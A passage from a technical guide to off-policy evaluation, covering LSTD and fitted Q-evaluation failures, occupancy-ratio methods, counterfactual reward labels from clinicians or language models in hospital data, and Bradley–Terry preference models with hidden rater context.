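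State aliasing makes the improvement impossible because different processes can produce the same data. Suppose A and B have the same feature, so the model must predict the same value for both. The steps in the data then all look alike, with a reward of 1 in 30% of them and 0 in the rest. A process in which every state gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 would produce the same data, and its value is 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3 everywhere. A method that is correct for that process must therefore return 3 from these data. In the original process, the best single estimate is 0.3, and an estimate of 3 has six times as much error.

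This argument assumes the records are separate steps in random order. Whole sequences would distinguish the two processes, because in one the reward comes only at the start. An analyst with merged states should therefore keep each patient's steps together, as the importance-sampling methods did on ModelFail.

When all states appear in the data but some look alike, a table that treats each distinct set of feature values as one state limits the largest error to 2/(1 − γ) times the smallest possible error. Thomas and Brunskill fitted this kind of table in ModelFail. For γ = 0.9, the error can be up to 20 times the smallest possible, but the method cannot diverge as LSTD can. It needs many records for each set of feature values, so it is impractical if every patient's features are unique.

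### A wrong value function can give the right average

These results are about estimating the whole value function. An evaluator often wants only the target policy's average return from the usual starting states, which is easier to estimate.

Jiang and Xie give an identity that shows why. If an estimated value function f is used in the direct method, the error of the result is

(1/(1 − γ)) × the average of [ f(s,a) − (reward + γ × f at the next step) ],

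where the average is over the states and actions that the target policy would visit, with later visits discounted. The quantity in brackets is the Bellman residual, the amount by which f disagrees with its own prediction one step later. Positive and negative residuals can cancel.

Suppose every episode starts in A. The LSTD estimate of 7.5 has a residual of 7.5 − (1 + 13.5) = −7 in A and 15 − 13.5 = 1.5 in B. The policy's discounted visits are 10% to A and 90% to B, so the average residual is −0.7 + 1.35 = 0.65. Dividing by 0.1 gives 6.5, the error of the estimate (7.5 instead of 1).

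LSTD makes the residuals cancel, but with the wrong weights. It weights each state by its share of the data times its feature, which is 0.3 for A and 1.4 for B. If two in every eleven logged steps started in A, these weights would be in the ratio 1 to 9, matching the target policy's visits. LSTD would then give a coefficient of 1 and the correct return of 1, but it would still predict 2 for B, whose true value is 0.

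### Realizability and Bellman completeness

Two conditions appear in most guarantees for these methods. Realizability means that the model can represent the target policy's true value function. Bellman completeness means that if the model can represent a function f, it can also represent the result of one exact update, f → reward + γ × f at the next step.

Fitted Q-evaluation needs more than realizability because it has to fit a new target in each round, not only the final answer. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result in which it diverges even with unlimited data and one feature that represents the true values exactly. It can also diverge in the two-state example if all rewards are zero and half of the steps start in state A. The true values are then zero, which θ = 0 represents exactly, but any nonzero starting coefficient grows by 8% per round. LSTD gives the correct θ = 0 here, since b = 0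 and A = −0.2. It needs realizability and a matrix A that is safely invertible.

Adding features to a model that is too simple helps with realizability, because the larger model can represent everything the smaller one could. But it can hurt completeness, because the larger model also contains new functions whose updates must be representable.

A patient spends two days in the hospital and then goes home for good, with rewards of 0.1, 1 and 0 in the three states. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 1, 1 and 0. A model that predicts one constant for all three states cannot represent these values, so they are not realizable. However, applying a Bellman update to any constant gives values within 0.5 of some constant.

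Adding a feature for being in the hospital makes the model predict a on both hospital days and b at home. This restores realizability, because the model can represent the true values with a = 1 and b = 0. But after one update, the two hospital days have the values 0.1 + 0.9a and 1 + 0.9b, which the model can match only if a − b = 1. With a = 5 and b = 0, the update is 1.8 away from the closest values the model can represent, so the model is further from completeness than before.

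A complete model is already realizable, so adding a feature cannot be what makes it realizable, but it can break completeness. If all the rewards in this example were zero, the constant model would be complete, because updating a constant gives another constant. Adding the hospital feature would make the model incomplete.

Completeness is sufficient but not necessary. In the example with nonzero rewards, fitted Q-evaluation still converges to the true values because the model assigns one number to each group of states. Fitting such a model only averages within groups, which cannot increase the largest error. Jiang and Xie explain that such models need realizability but not completeness, although the data must cover the states that the target policy would visit in the grouped version of the process.

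Jiang and Xie describe a 2021 result that, for value functions in general, no method can succeed on realizability and good coverage alone. An analyst has to assume something more about the features, the transitions or the data. One sufficient assumption is a linear MDP, in which the rewards and all transition probabilities are linear in known features, so every update is too.

Choosing the function with the smallest squared residual in the records is also unreliable. The residual includes noise from chance variation in the next state, and the amount of noise depends on the function being tested. A function that gives all possible next states the same value has less of this noise, so it can look better than the true one. Analysts usually fit a second model to estimate the noise and subtract it, but this model must be able to represent the updates of every candidate function. The same difficulty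 affects choosing the network size or number of rounds for fitted Q-evaluation.

### Estimating the occupancy ratio instead

Another method estimates the occupancy ratio ω(s,a), which is how often the target policy would visit each state-action pair divided by how often that pair appears in the data. In the two-state example, with all episodes starting in A, the ratio is 0.1/0.3 = 1/3 for A and 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29 for B. The weighted average reward is 0.3 × (1/3) × 1 = 0.1, and dividing by 1 − γ gives the correct return of 1.

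van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, estimate this ratio in rounds. Their method, FORE, starts with ω = 1. In each round it takes the current weighted data, moves every case one step forward under the target policy, and mixes the result with the starting states in the proportions γ and 1 − γ. It then fits a new ratio to this mixture, with the logarithm of the ratio as the model's output.

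The fit minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. Moving both distributions one step forward never increases this divergence, and mixing both with the same starting states multiplies it by at most γ. Fitted Q-evaluation lacks this match between fitting and updating, because its update is stable when errors are weighted by the target policy's visits, but its regression weights them by the logged data.

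FORE therefore replaces Bellman completeness with the requirement that the model can represent the true occupancy ratio. If the model cannot, the remaining error depends on the closest ratio it can represent, with a factor of up to 1/(1 − γ). In the two-state example, the feature that cannot represent the values is still enough to represent the ratio, because the exponential of a multiple of the feature, scaled to average 1, can match any positive ratio between two states.

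The estimated ratio has two further uses. In a doubly robust estimator, it corrects a value function's residuals. With the LSTD predictions of 7.5 and 15, the estimate is

[ 0.1 × 7.5 + 0.3 × (1/3) × 7 + 0.7 × (9/7) × (−1.5) ] / 0.1 = 1,

so the right ratio removes the whole error. The ratio can also weight the regressions in fitted Q-evaluation, which makes the rounds converge. In the two-state example this gives a coefficient of 0.36, so the method is stable but still undervalues A.

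van der Laan and Kallus tested these ideas on two problems in which the features represented the true values exactly but were not complete. In one, with seven states, ordinary fitted Q-evaluation multiplied its coefficient error by 2.1 in every round, while weighting by the ratio reduced this to 0.80. In the other, which had continuous states and actions, the RMSE with 10,000 logged steps was about 41,800 for fitted Q-evaluation and 0.052 for the weighted version. A minimax method using the same value features did better still, at 0.025. Using the FORE ratio to weight the rewards directly gave 0.428, worse than the 0.319 of an earlier ratio method. The model could represent the true ratio in both problems by design, which an evaluator could not assume.

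The method also needs data on every state and action the target policy reaches. If some are missing, a variant follows the policy only until it reaches one of them. If rewards are never negative, the value collected up to that point is a lower bound on the policy's value. The variant also estimates the share of the policy's discounted time that comes after that point. If that share is 5% and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the true average reward per step is at most 0.05 above the lower bound, apart from estimation error.

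FORE does not use the logging policy's action probabilities, but it assumes that the recorded state and action determine the distribution of the next state. It therefore cannot correct for unrecorded severity.

### Looking two steps ahead

Part of the trouble comes from relying on the model's own estimate after a single step. Biswas, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations*, combine the one-step residual with a two-step version, which uses two observed rewards before turning to the model. With a share α on the two-step residual, the update shrinks errors by a factor of

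(1 − α)γ + αγ².

For γ = 0.9, this is 0.9 at α = 0, 0.855 at α = 0.5 and 0.81 at α = 1. The largest error in the value function is at most 10, 6.9 and 5.3 times the largest mixed residual, respectively. In the worst case, these smaller multiples bring no gain, because the two-step residual of a given function can be up to 1.9 times its one-step residual.

It can still help a lot in a particular problem. In the two-state example with 30% of the data from state A, the two-step version of the LSTD equation has A = 0.346 instead of 0.04. The coefficient falls from 7.5 to 0.87, and the approximation factor falls from 25 to 2.8. An equal mixture of the one-step and two-step equations gives a coefficient of 1.55 and a factor of 5.0.

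The full method looks for a value function whose residuals average to zero when multiplied by each of a set of test functions, called critics. LSTD is the case where the only critics are the model's own features. Biswas and colleagues add predictions of the features one and two steps ahead, learned from a separate part of the data. Instead of completeness, the method assumes that the critics can detect every important error in the candidate value functions.

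Small residuals do not guarantee accurate values. If the analyst uses every possible critic in the two-state example and minimizes the mean squared residual, the coefficient is −1.09. Both predicted values are then negative, even though no reward is negative.

Two-step residuals also require the product of two importance weights, so they need action probabilities and have higher variance. In simulations and robotic manipulation tasks, intermediate mixtures sometimes gave better estimates than either extreme. Biswas and colleagues leave open how to choose α from logged data. They tested partial observation in one simulated environment, but their theory assumes a fully observed state.

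### The right features for an incomplete state

Even realizability does little to prevent value-estimation errors when part of the state is hidden. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) studies a control problem simple enough to solve exactly. A controller observes one variable, v, and tries to keep it near zero at low cost, while a hidden variable keeps pushing v away. The true expected future cost given v is quadratic in v, and the LSTD model can represent any quadratic.

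At the best setting available to the controller, the true curvature of this function was 1.11, but LSTD estimated 16.7. The hidden variable, on average, restores the deviations that the controller removes, so v seems to return toward zero very slowly from one step to the next. LSTD links these single steps as if v alone determined what came next, so it predicts that deviations will last, and keep adding costs, for much longer than they do.

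LSTD was evaluating the same policy that generated the data, so policy mismatch did not cause this error. The time steps were very short, with a discount factor of 0.9975 per step. At that value, even the guarantee for matching policies allows an approximation factor of about 14.

These experiments involve online learning rather than offline evaluation, but the same estimates would mislead an evaluator comparing policies. A controller that learned from them moved toward a policy with a cost 35% higher than that of the best policy available to it. Gözel found that looking further ahead before relying on the value estimate moved learning back toward the best policy. Adding memory of past observations did not help in these experiments, but the paper does not claim that this holds in general. In ModelFail, by contrast, the previous action was enough to solve the problem.

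### What each method needs

Every method in the table needs enough data, and all except plain regression also need a recorded state sufficient to predict what happens next.

| Method | What the model must represent | What else it needs | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain regression, one decision | The reward, where the target policy acts | Overlap | Importance-weighted errors do not average to zero |
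| Fitted Q-evaluation | The update of every function in the class | Coverage of the states and actions the target policy would reach | Estimates keep growing or change with the number of rounds |
| LSTD | The true value function | A matrix A that is safely invertible | Very large coefficients, impossible values, or a change of sign after a small change in the data |
| Table of grouped states | Values that are nearly equal within each group | Enough records for each group | Estimates change when the analyst splits the groups |
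| Minimax and mixed residuals | The true value function, with critics that can detect errors in the others | Action probabilities, if the method uses importance weights | New critics reveal large residuals, or estimates vary widely with α |
| Occupancy ratio (FORE) | The logarithm of the true ratio | Coverage, and a ratio above zero throughout the data | Weighted data fail to match the expected flow between states, or a few records have most of the weight |
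| Fitted Q-evaluation weighted by occupancy | The true value function, and a good estimate of the ratio | The same coverage as FORE | Rounds converge, but ratio-weighted residuals do not average to zero |

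## Decide whether to add expert or AI-generated reward labels

Better features help little if the records contain few cases of the actions the target policy would take. In that case, an evaluator can ask a clinician or a language model to predict what a different action would have achieved. For example, if a patient received 20 milliequivalents (mEq) of potassium, the evaluator might ask whether 40 mEq would have brought the patient's potassium level into range. Researchers call such a prediction a counterfactual annotation, or a label for short.

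Labels can be biased, and they can be noisier than real rewards. If the true mean reward is r(s,a), the labels average r(s,a) + ε(s,a), where ε is the bias. The extra noise adds Δ to the variance. Collecting more labels from the same source averages out the noise but does not remove the bias.

### Why labels cannot simply join the records

In the earlier hospital example, software treats 20% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones. Clinicians could add labels by predicting how the 400 untreated mild patients would have done with treatment. Adding these labels to the 1,000 records gives 1,400 cases, of which 900 are mild. Even if the predictions are exactly right on average and the reward model is perfect, the estimate for treating everyone becomes (900 × 0.9 + 500 × 0.5)/1,400 = 0.757 instead of 0.70, because the labels change the mix of patients.

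Mandyam and colleagues tested this kind of pooling in CANDOR (posted in December 2024 and later revised). In a small simulation with accurate labels and a correct reward model, a doubly robust estimator had an RMSE of 0.317 on the pooled data, compared with 0.108 for the standard version without labels. Nearly all of the difference was bias, which they attribute to a change in the mix of contexts (states).

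The test as described does not quite fit that explanation. Each record received one label, for the only other action, so every context appeared twice and the mix of contexts stayed the same. Pooling should therefore have been harmless, and the 0.317 may come from some detail of the code. The hospital example is a better reason to avoid pooling.

Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, proposed an estimator that keeps the mix of patients fixed. CANDOR calls it IS+. Each patient gets a total share of 1, which the analyst divides between the recorded reward and any labels. Let u_i(a) be patient i's share for action a, and let ū(a|s,a') be the average share for a among patients in state s who received a'. Action a then appears in the combined data with probability

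π_b⁺(a|s) = Σ_a' ū(a|s,a') π_b(a'|s),

and the estimate is

V̂_IS+ = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_a u_i(a) [ π_e(a|s_i)/π_b⁺(a|s_i) ] c_i(a),

where c_i(a) is the recorded reward for the action the patient received and the label for any other action.

If every patient has a label for the option they did not receive, and both shares are 1/2, then π_b⁺ is also 1/2. The estimate for treating everyone then uses each patient's result with treatment, whether real or predicted. Labels can also cover an action the logging policy never took, which ordinary importance sampling would score as zero.

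IS+ counts a label as if it were a real reward, so biased labels can bias its estimate. If the labels are 0.1 too high and half of the patients depend on one, the estimate is 0.05 too high, no matter how many patients there are. Tang and Wiens advise collecting labels only after a policy has passed every check on existing records. They left the quality of human labels to later experiments.

### Three places to put a label

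Labels can go into the doubly robust estimator's reward model, its weighted correction, or both. Let r̂⁺ be a reward model fitted to real rewards and labels together. CANDOR compares three estimators:

| Estimator | Reward model | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|
| DM+-IS | r̂⁺, fitted with labels | w_i ( r_i − r̂⁺(s_i,a_i) ), real rewards only |
| DM-IS+ | r̂, fitted without labels | Σ_a u_i(a) [ π_e(a∣s_i)/π_b⁺(a∣s_i) ] ( c_i(a) − r̂(s_i,a) ) |
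| DM+-IS+ | r̂⁺, fitted with labels | The same as DM-IS+, with r̂⁺ in place of r̂ |

To find the bias of DM-IS+, let L(a|s) be the fraction of π_b⁺(a|s) that comes from labels. The combined outcomes for action a average r(s,a) + L(a|s) ε(s,a), so the average correction in state s is

Σ_a π_e(a|s) [ r(s,a) + L(a|s) ε(s,a) − r̂(s,a) ].

Adding the direct method's part, Σ_a π_e(a|s) r̂(s,a), cancels r̂ and leaves the true value plus

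Bias = E_s [ Σ_a π_e(a|s) L(a|s) ε(s,a) ].

DM+-IS+ has the same bias because its reward model cancels in the same way. The reward model in DM+-IS also cancels, as in the ordinary doubly robust estimator, but the correction contains only real rewards, so no label error remains.

This guarantee still requires correct action probabilities, separate data for fitting r̂⁺, and overlap. Labels cannot replace overlap because if the logging policy never took an action, there are no observed rewards to correct the model for that action, and the labels' error passes into the estimate.

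DM+-IS is therefore safe from biased labels only where the records alone could give an unbiased estimate. In that case, the labels can at most reduce the variance.

The hospital example shows how much depends on the action probabilities. Suppose that every untreated patient has a label for treatment, but the reward model still omits severity. With unlimited data, the estimates for treating everyone (true value 0.70) are:

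| Estimator | Recorded probabilities, accurate labels | Recorded probabilities, labels 0.1 too high | Probabilities estimated without severity, accurate labels | Probabilities estimated without severity, labels 0.1 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method, no labels | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Doubly robust, no labels | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| DM+ (direct method with labels) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
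| DM+-IS | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| IS+, DM-IS+ and DM+-IS+ | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Regardless of the labels, DM+-IS is right with recorded probabilities and wrong with probabilities that omit severity. In the second case, accurate labels raise the reward model's prediction to 0.70, but the faulty correction lowers the estimate back to 0.58. The other estimators that use labels do better here because every patient has a label and equal shares make π_b⁺ equal to 1/2, so the true action probabilities don't matter.

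The labels in this example also contain information that the reward model lacks, because a clinician who reads the whole chart may recognize a severe case. A language model that receives only the reward model's inputs cannot identify these cases. If it predicted a 58% recovery rate for every untreated patient, DM+ would stay at 0.58.

### What the CANDOR experiments tested

Mandyam and colleagues used three simulated settings and one set of hospital records. One of the simulated settings, Heartsteps, simulates an app that prompts people to walk. Another, a sepsis simulator, normally covers a sequence of treatments, but they ran it for one step at a time.

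| Setting | Records | Labels | Actions | Policies | Misspecified reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-context bandit | 100 | 100 | 2 | Nine pairs, from splits of 10/90, 50/50 and 90/10 | Sees a random context half of the time |
| Heartsteps | 200 | 200 | 2 | The same nine pairs | Omits the treatment effect |
| Sepsis | 700 | 700 | 8 | Six logging policies, one target | Uses 168 features in place of the two that determine reward |
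| MIMIC-IV potassium | 652 | Varies | 5 | One pair, both estimated | None imposed, linear regression |

When the reward model was correct, the direct method and the doubly robust estimator did best without any labels. Among the methods that used labels, the labels' bias mattered much more than their noise. When the reward model was misspecified, DM+-IS had the lowest RMSE or came close to it at every level of label bias in Heartsteps and sepsis. The methods that used labels in the correction got worse as the bias grew, as the formula predicts.

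The three misspecified models are wrong in different ways, however, and one of them may do no harm at all.

In the bandit, the two actions have mean rewards of 1 and 2 in one context and zero in the other, so they average 0.5 and 1.0. A model that is given a random context half of the time has the right one in three cases out of four. It learns 0.75 and 1.5 for the first context and 0.25 and 0.5 for the second, which gives the same averages. The policies probably ignore the context, since the same pairs of probabilities are also used for Heartsteps, which has 80 contexts. If so, the omission is harmless because neither policy responds to the information the model lacks. The direct method would converge to the right answer, for example 0.95 for a policy that takes the better action 90% of the time. Any error it showed with 100 records could be chance, so a reader should check how Mandyam and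 colleagues' public code defines the policies before calling it bias.

The Heartsteps model has the opposite problem. The simulator predicts steps from a gradual decline, the previous day's steps and a treatment effect that is nonzero only after a prompt. If the decline and the previous day's steps do not depend on whether the app sends a prompt, as the description suggests, a model without the treatment effect predicts the same reward either way.

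Suppose a prompt adds 0.3 to the mean reward, as in the simulator. If the logging policy sent prompts 10% of the time and the target policy would send them 90% of the time, the direct method's estimate would be about 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 too low. Accurate labels for the missing action would move the model's single prediction to the midpoint between the two actions' mean rewards, which is still 0.12 too low. Labels can't make a model distinguish between actions if it has no input for the action. In three of the nine policy pairs, the two policies are identical, so this misspecification does no harm.

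The sepsis setting mixes misspecification with missing overlap. The target policy takes three of the treatments 10% of the time each. One logging policy never takes any of these three, another omits two of them and another omits one. In these three cases, between 10% and 30% of the target policy's choices have no real outcomes, so the proof that DM+-IS is unbiased does not apply. (The paper lists nine probabilities, adding up to 1.1, for the sixth logging policy, although there are only eight treatments. This is presumably a misprint.)

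It is also unclear how misspecified the sepsis model is. It encodes the context and the action as 168 indicators, and a count of abnormal vital signs can still be a linear function of them. The model has about four records per coefficient, so some of its error may come from too little data, and extra labels would reduce that error. The published results average over all six logging policies, so they can't show how much of the benefit came from correcting misspecification and how much from adding data.

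### What the results say about combined errors

The experiments suggest only that, when the action probabilities are known and the labels may be biased, it is safer to put the labels in the reward model than in the correction.

They are less informative about how label errors and misspecification compound. With correct probabilities and overlap, neither error biases DM+-IS, but both affect its variance through the total error of r̂⁺. In the earlier example of an action that the logging policy takes 5% of the time, a model error of Δ adds 19Δ² to the variance. If an omitted variable makes the model 0.1 too high and biased labels push it up by another 0.1, this term quadruples, but if the labels push it down by 0.1, the term disappears. Biased labels can therefore raise or lower the variance depending on their direction, and a test with one misspecified model per setting cannot cover the possibilities.

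Mandyam and colleagues tested inaccurate action probabilities only in the bandit, where the bias of DM+-IS grew as the probabilities became less accurate. They did not test what happens when the probabilities and the reward model omit the same variable, which is the most worrying case for hospital records.

### Labels from language models

For the potassium records, Mandyam and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to predict each patient's potassium level after a different dose. They scored the prediction as 1 if it fell between 3.5 and 5 mmol/L and 0 otherwise. With 100 labels, DM+-IS had the lowest RMSE and IS+ the highest. More labels improved DM+-IS at first and then made little difference. DM+ came close to DM+-IS, which Mandyam and colleagues take as a sign that the reward model was reasonably accurate.

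This ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because the "true" value was the average outcome of the patients with kidney disease, who were not the patients in the logged records. Damaged kidneys clear potassium more slowly, so the same dose can have a different result. An estimator could correctly predict how the kidney patients' doses would work for the logged patients and still appear wrong.

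Converting a predicted level into a reward also introduces bias. Suppose a model correctly predicts an average level of 4.8 after a given dose, and patients vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.4. About 69% of them will be in range, but the label is 1 for all of them. If the model correctly predicts an average of 5.1 instead, about 40% will be in range, but the label is 0 for all of them. An evaluator can avoid this bias by using the predicted probability of being in range, or by averaging the reward over a predicted distribution of levels.

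*APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to two treatments (potassium, and concentrated saline for low sodium) and five language models: o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all five. Each prompt contained the patient's condition and a passage from a clinical reference on what matters for the prediction.

The researchers checked accuracy by asking the models to predict each patient's potassium or sodium level after the dose the patient actually received. The models sorted these levels into clinical categories, such as below, within and above the normal range, with F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.79 to 0.89 for potassium and 0.74 to 0.81 for sodium. The labels are meant to estimate the effects of unusual doses, but clinicians choose doses to suit their patients, so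 these scores do not show how well the models predict those effects.

If the action probabilities are known, importance weights w_i can adapt this check to the target policy. The labeler predicts the reward g_i for each recorded action without seeing the observed reward r_i. The average of w_i (g_i − r_i) then estimates the labels' bias over the target policy's actions. The estimate does not cover actions that never appear in the records.

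*APRIL* used DM+ without a weighted correction because the researchers had to estimate both policies. The hospital table shows why that can be sensible, but without the correction, bias in the labels can bias the estimate. The researchers created different policies by splitting the patients by sex, a related disease or dose. The labels helped most in the dose split, where the policies had little in common, and cut the RMSE by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. In the split by sex, the policies were nearly the same, so there was little error to remove, and some models' labels gave no significant improvement.

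The potassium result needs some caution. *APRIL* used a smooth reward that is 1 within the normal range and falls slowly outside it. With CANDOR's range of 3.5 to 5 mmol/L, a severely low level of 2.5 would still get a reward of 0.92, so even a poor prediction of potassium gives nearly the right reward. The 49% reduction is more informative because the sodium reward is much stricter, at only 0.14 for a level 5 units below the normal range. As in CANDOR, the benchmark came from a different group of patients.

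The improvement leveled off at about 700 labels for potassium and 500 for sodium. Combining labels from two language models was no better than using the best one alone. Mandyam and colleagues suggest tracking the entropy of the actions in the combined data,

H = −Σ_a p(a) ln p(a),

where p(a) is the share of real and labeled cases with action a. Entropy is highest when all doses are equally common, and they suggest that further labels add little once it is near that maximum. This is a reasonable sign that the labels cover all the doses. It reveals nothing about their accuracy, since wrong labels would give the same entropy.

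### How many labels are worth having

A small number of biased labels can reduce the error while a large number increases it. Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out where the change occurs for DM+-IS when the reward model is a table of averages. Suppose that one state and action has m real rewards with variance σ², plus k labels. Leaving aside interactions with other actions in the same state, the part of the variance that the labels affect is proportional to

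[ k²ε² + (1 − π_b) ( mσ² + k(σ² + Δ) ) ] / (m + k)².

The k²ε² term comes from the labels' bias, and the rest comes from noise. The first label does no harm if

ε² ≤ (1 − π_b) [ (m + 1)σ²/m − Δ ].

Take an action that the logging policy chose 20% of the time, with ten real records and a success rate of 50%, and labels no noisier than real outcomes. The first label helps even if the labels' bias is as large as 0.46. Further labels are a different matter, as this table shows. Each entry is the variance term relative to having no labels:

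| Label bias | 1 label | 3 labels | 10 labels | 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.98 | 1.20 | 2.50 | 5.72 |

With a bias of 0.2, three labels are best, ten are no better than none, and fifty make the estimate noisier. With a bias of 0.1 or less, every additional label helps. The more real data there is, the smaller the bias must be. With 100 real records, it would have to be below about 0.03 for every label to help.

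Labels that are nearly unbiased but very noisy can follow the reverse pattern. A few add more noise than they remove, but a large batch averages the noise out. The formula gives labels and real rewards equal weight. CANDOR recommends giving labels less weight in the reward model when the analyst knows they are imperfect, but it does not test this.

Xiang and colleagues developed a method for choosing which cases to label and which sources to ask. It reduced the mean squared error by 20.6% in a simulated clinic with four sources. It also reduced the error by 10.8% in an education task they built from 6.1 million interactions between students and problems, where Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted how long a student would take to respond. Adding about 26% more evaluation records in the clinic, or 12% more in the education task, would reduce the error by a similar amount,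 so labels are worth buying only if they cost less than those extra records.

Those figures apply when the analyst knows each source's bias and noise. When Xiang and colleagues estimated the bias and noise from a pilot, the reductions were still 19.1% and 8.5%. But the pilot used 20 real rewards for every combination of context and action, or 10,000 in the simulated clinic, which is ten times as many as were used to fit the reward model. A hospital with that much data on rare doses would have little need for labels. In practice, an evaluator would have to estimate the labels' bias for broad groups of patients and actions, and the allocation would be less precise.

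### When there are several decisions

CANDOR and the study by Xiang and colleagues both leave sequences of decisions to future work. *APRIL* also treats each dose as a separate decision, although patients could receive another dose every four hours.

Labeling is much harder when decisions are sequential. A different dose changes the patient's next state as well as the immediate result, so the labeler would have to predict the total reward if the target policy made all the later decisions. A clinician may find that hard to do for an unfamiliar policy, and a language model would have to simulate the rest of the patient's stay.

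In principle, it is still safest to use such labels to fit the model. Under its usual conditions, the sequential doubly robust estimator would stay unbiased even if Q̂ were fitted partly to labels. But the product of importance weights multiplies the errors in Q̂ at later steps, so labels that are accurate enough for a single decision could make the estimate for a long sequence much noisier.

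## Evaluate a language model with a learned preference model

Suppose a company has ratings of its current model's answers and wants to know how people would judge a new model. The state is the prompt with any earlier conversation, the action is the whole response, and the logging policy is the current model. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) describes the task as estimating, without another human study, how human raters would judge a different policy.

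Unlike the hospital, the company can run the new model on old prompts and read the responses. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) point out in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that grading text costs much more than generating it. The direct method is therefore to generate new responses, score them with a reward model fitted to the old ratings, and average the scores.

### What Bradley–Terry scores can represent

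Raters often compare two responses instead of giving each one a number. The Bradley–Terry model turns these comparisons into a reward by assuming that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

Here x is the prompt, and y₁ and y₂ are the responses. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so the scores have no natural zero. A more useful measure of value is the win rate, the probability that a rater prefers the new model's response to another model's response to the same prompt.

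The formula restricts which combinations of preferences are possible. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. An evaluator can check such predictions against held-out comparisons.

Preference cycles are impossible under this model, but they can arise easily. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that three raters can produce a cycle even if each has a consistent ranking. If the rankings are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the old model gives the three responses equally often, the fitted scores are equal and the predicted win rate is 50% for every pair. But a new model that always answers A would win 67% of comparisons with a competitor that always answers B.

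The prediction is right against the old model, however. The new model would tie when the old one answers A, win 67% of the time against B and win 33% of the time against C, for an average of 50%. More generally, if the preference model has a separate score for every response and the logged pairs are independent draws from the old model, maximum likelihood makes the errors for each response average to zero. The fitted scores then give the right win rate against the old model, even when Bradley–Terry is wrong. This guarantee does not cover a different opponent, or a neural network that cannot adjust each response's score separately.

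*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a more general preference model that scores the pair jointly, with s(y,y') = −s(y',y). The model can represent cyclic preferences, but its inputs must still include anything else that affects the choice, including who is choosing.

### When the data omit who the raters were

Bradley–Terry treats disagreement as random noise. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives the formula by assuming that annotators' biases follow a standard logistic distribution for all prompts and responses. Real disagreements often have a pattern, as in this example of programmers choosing between a detailed explanation and a short answer:

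| Raters | Share of old ratings | Share of new model's users | Prefer the detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 20% | 75% | 90% |
| Experts | 80% | 25% | 30% |

In the old ratings, the detailed explanation wins 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42% of comparisons. A preference model that isn't given the rater's group learns a score difference of ln(0.42/0.58) = −0.32, which reproduces the 42% exactly. The company wants to use a new language model, which always explains in detail, in a course taken mostly by beginners. There, it would win 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75% of comparisons against short answers, but the preference model still predicts 42%.

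Importance weights for the responses would not help, because they leave the mix of raters unchanged. If the company recorded each rater's group, it could weight beginners' ratings by 0.75/0.20 = 3.75 and experts' by 0.25/0.80 ≈ 0.31, which would bring the estimate to 75%.

The pooled score also undervalues a model that adapts to its users. With the original mix of users, a model that gives beginners detailed answers and experts short ones would win 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 74% of comparisons with the opposite style. The pooled score predicts only 0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.58 = 55%.

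*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context. It proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to uniformly chosen pairs ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that raters prefer a response to the alternatives. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average benefit. For example, a college-admissions chatbot could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users with low incomes and is a 1-point inconvenience to the others. Mentioning the grant then has an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but raters prefer the response without it in 80% of comparisons.

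Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. An evaluator therefore has to decide what "value" means before collecting ratings. An evaluator can estimate a win rate from comparisons, but estimating average benefit requires a measure of how much each person gains or loses.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explicitly defines the Borda count so that it also depends on the competing responses. In the earlier cycle, A scores 67% if the competitor is always B and 33% if it is always C. Scores learned from one old model's responses may therefore not apply to another comparison.

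To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a distribution of scores to each response instead of a single score. They then calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the responses explain. They tested this on a dataset in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. One version of the method gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the combined data with no label for which standard the raters had used.

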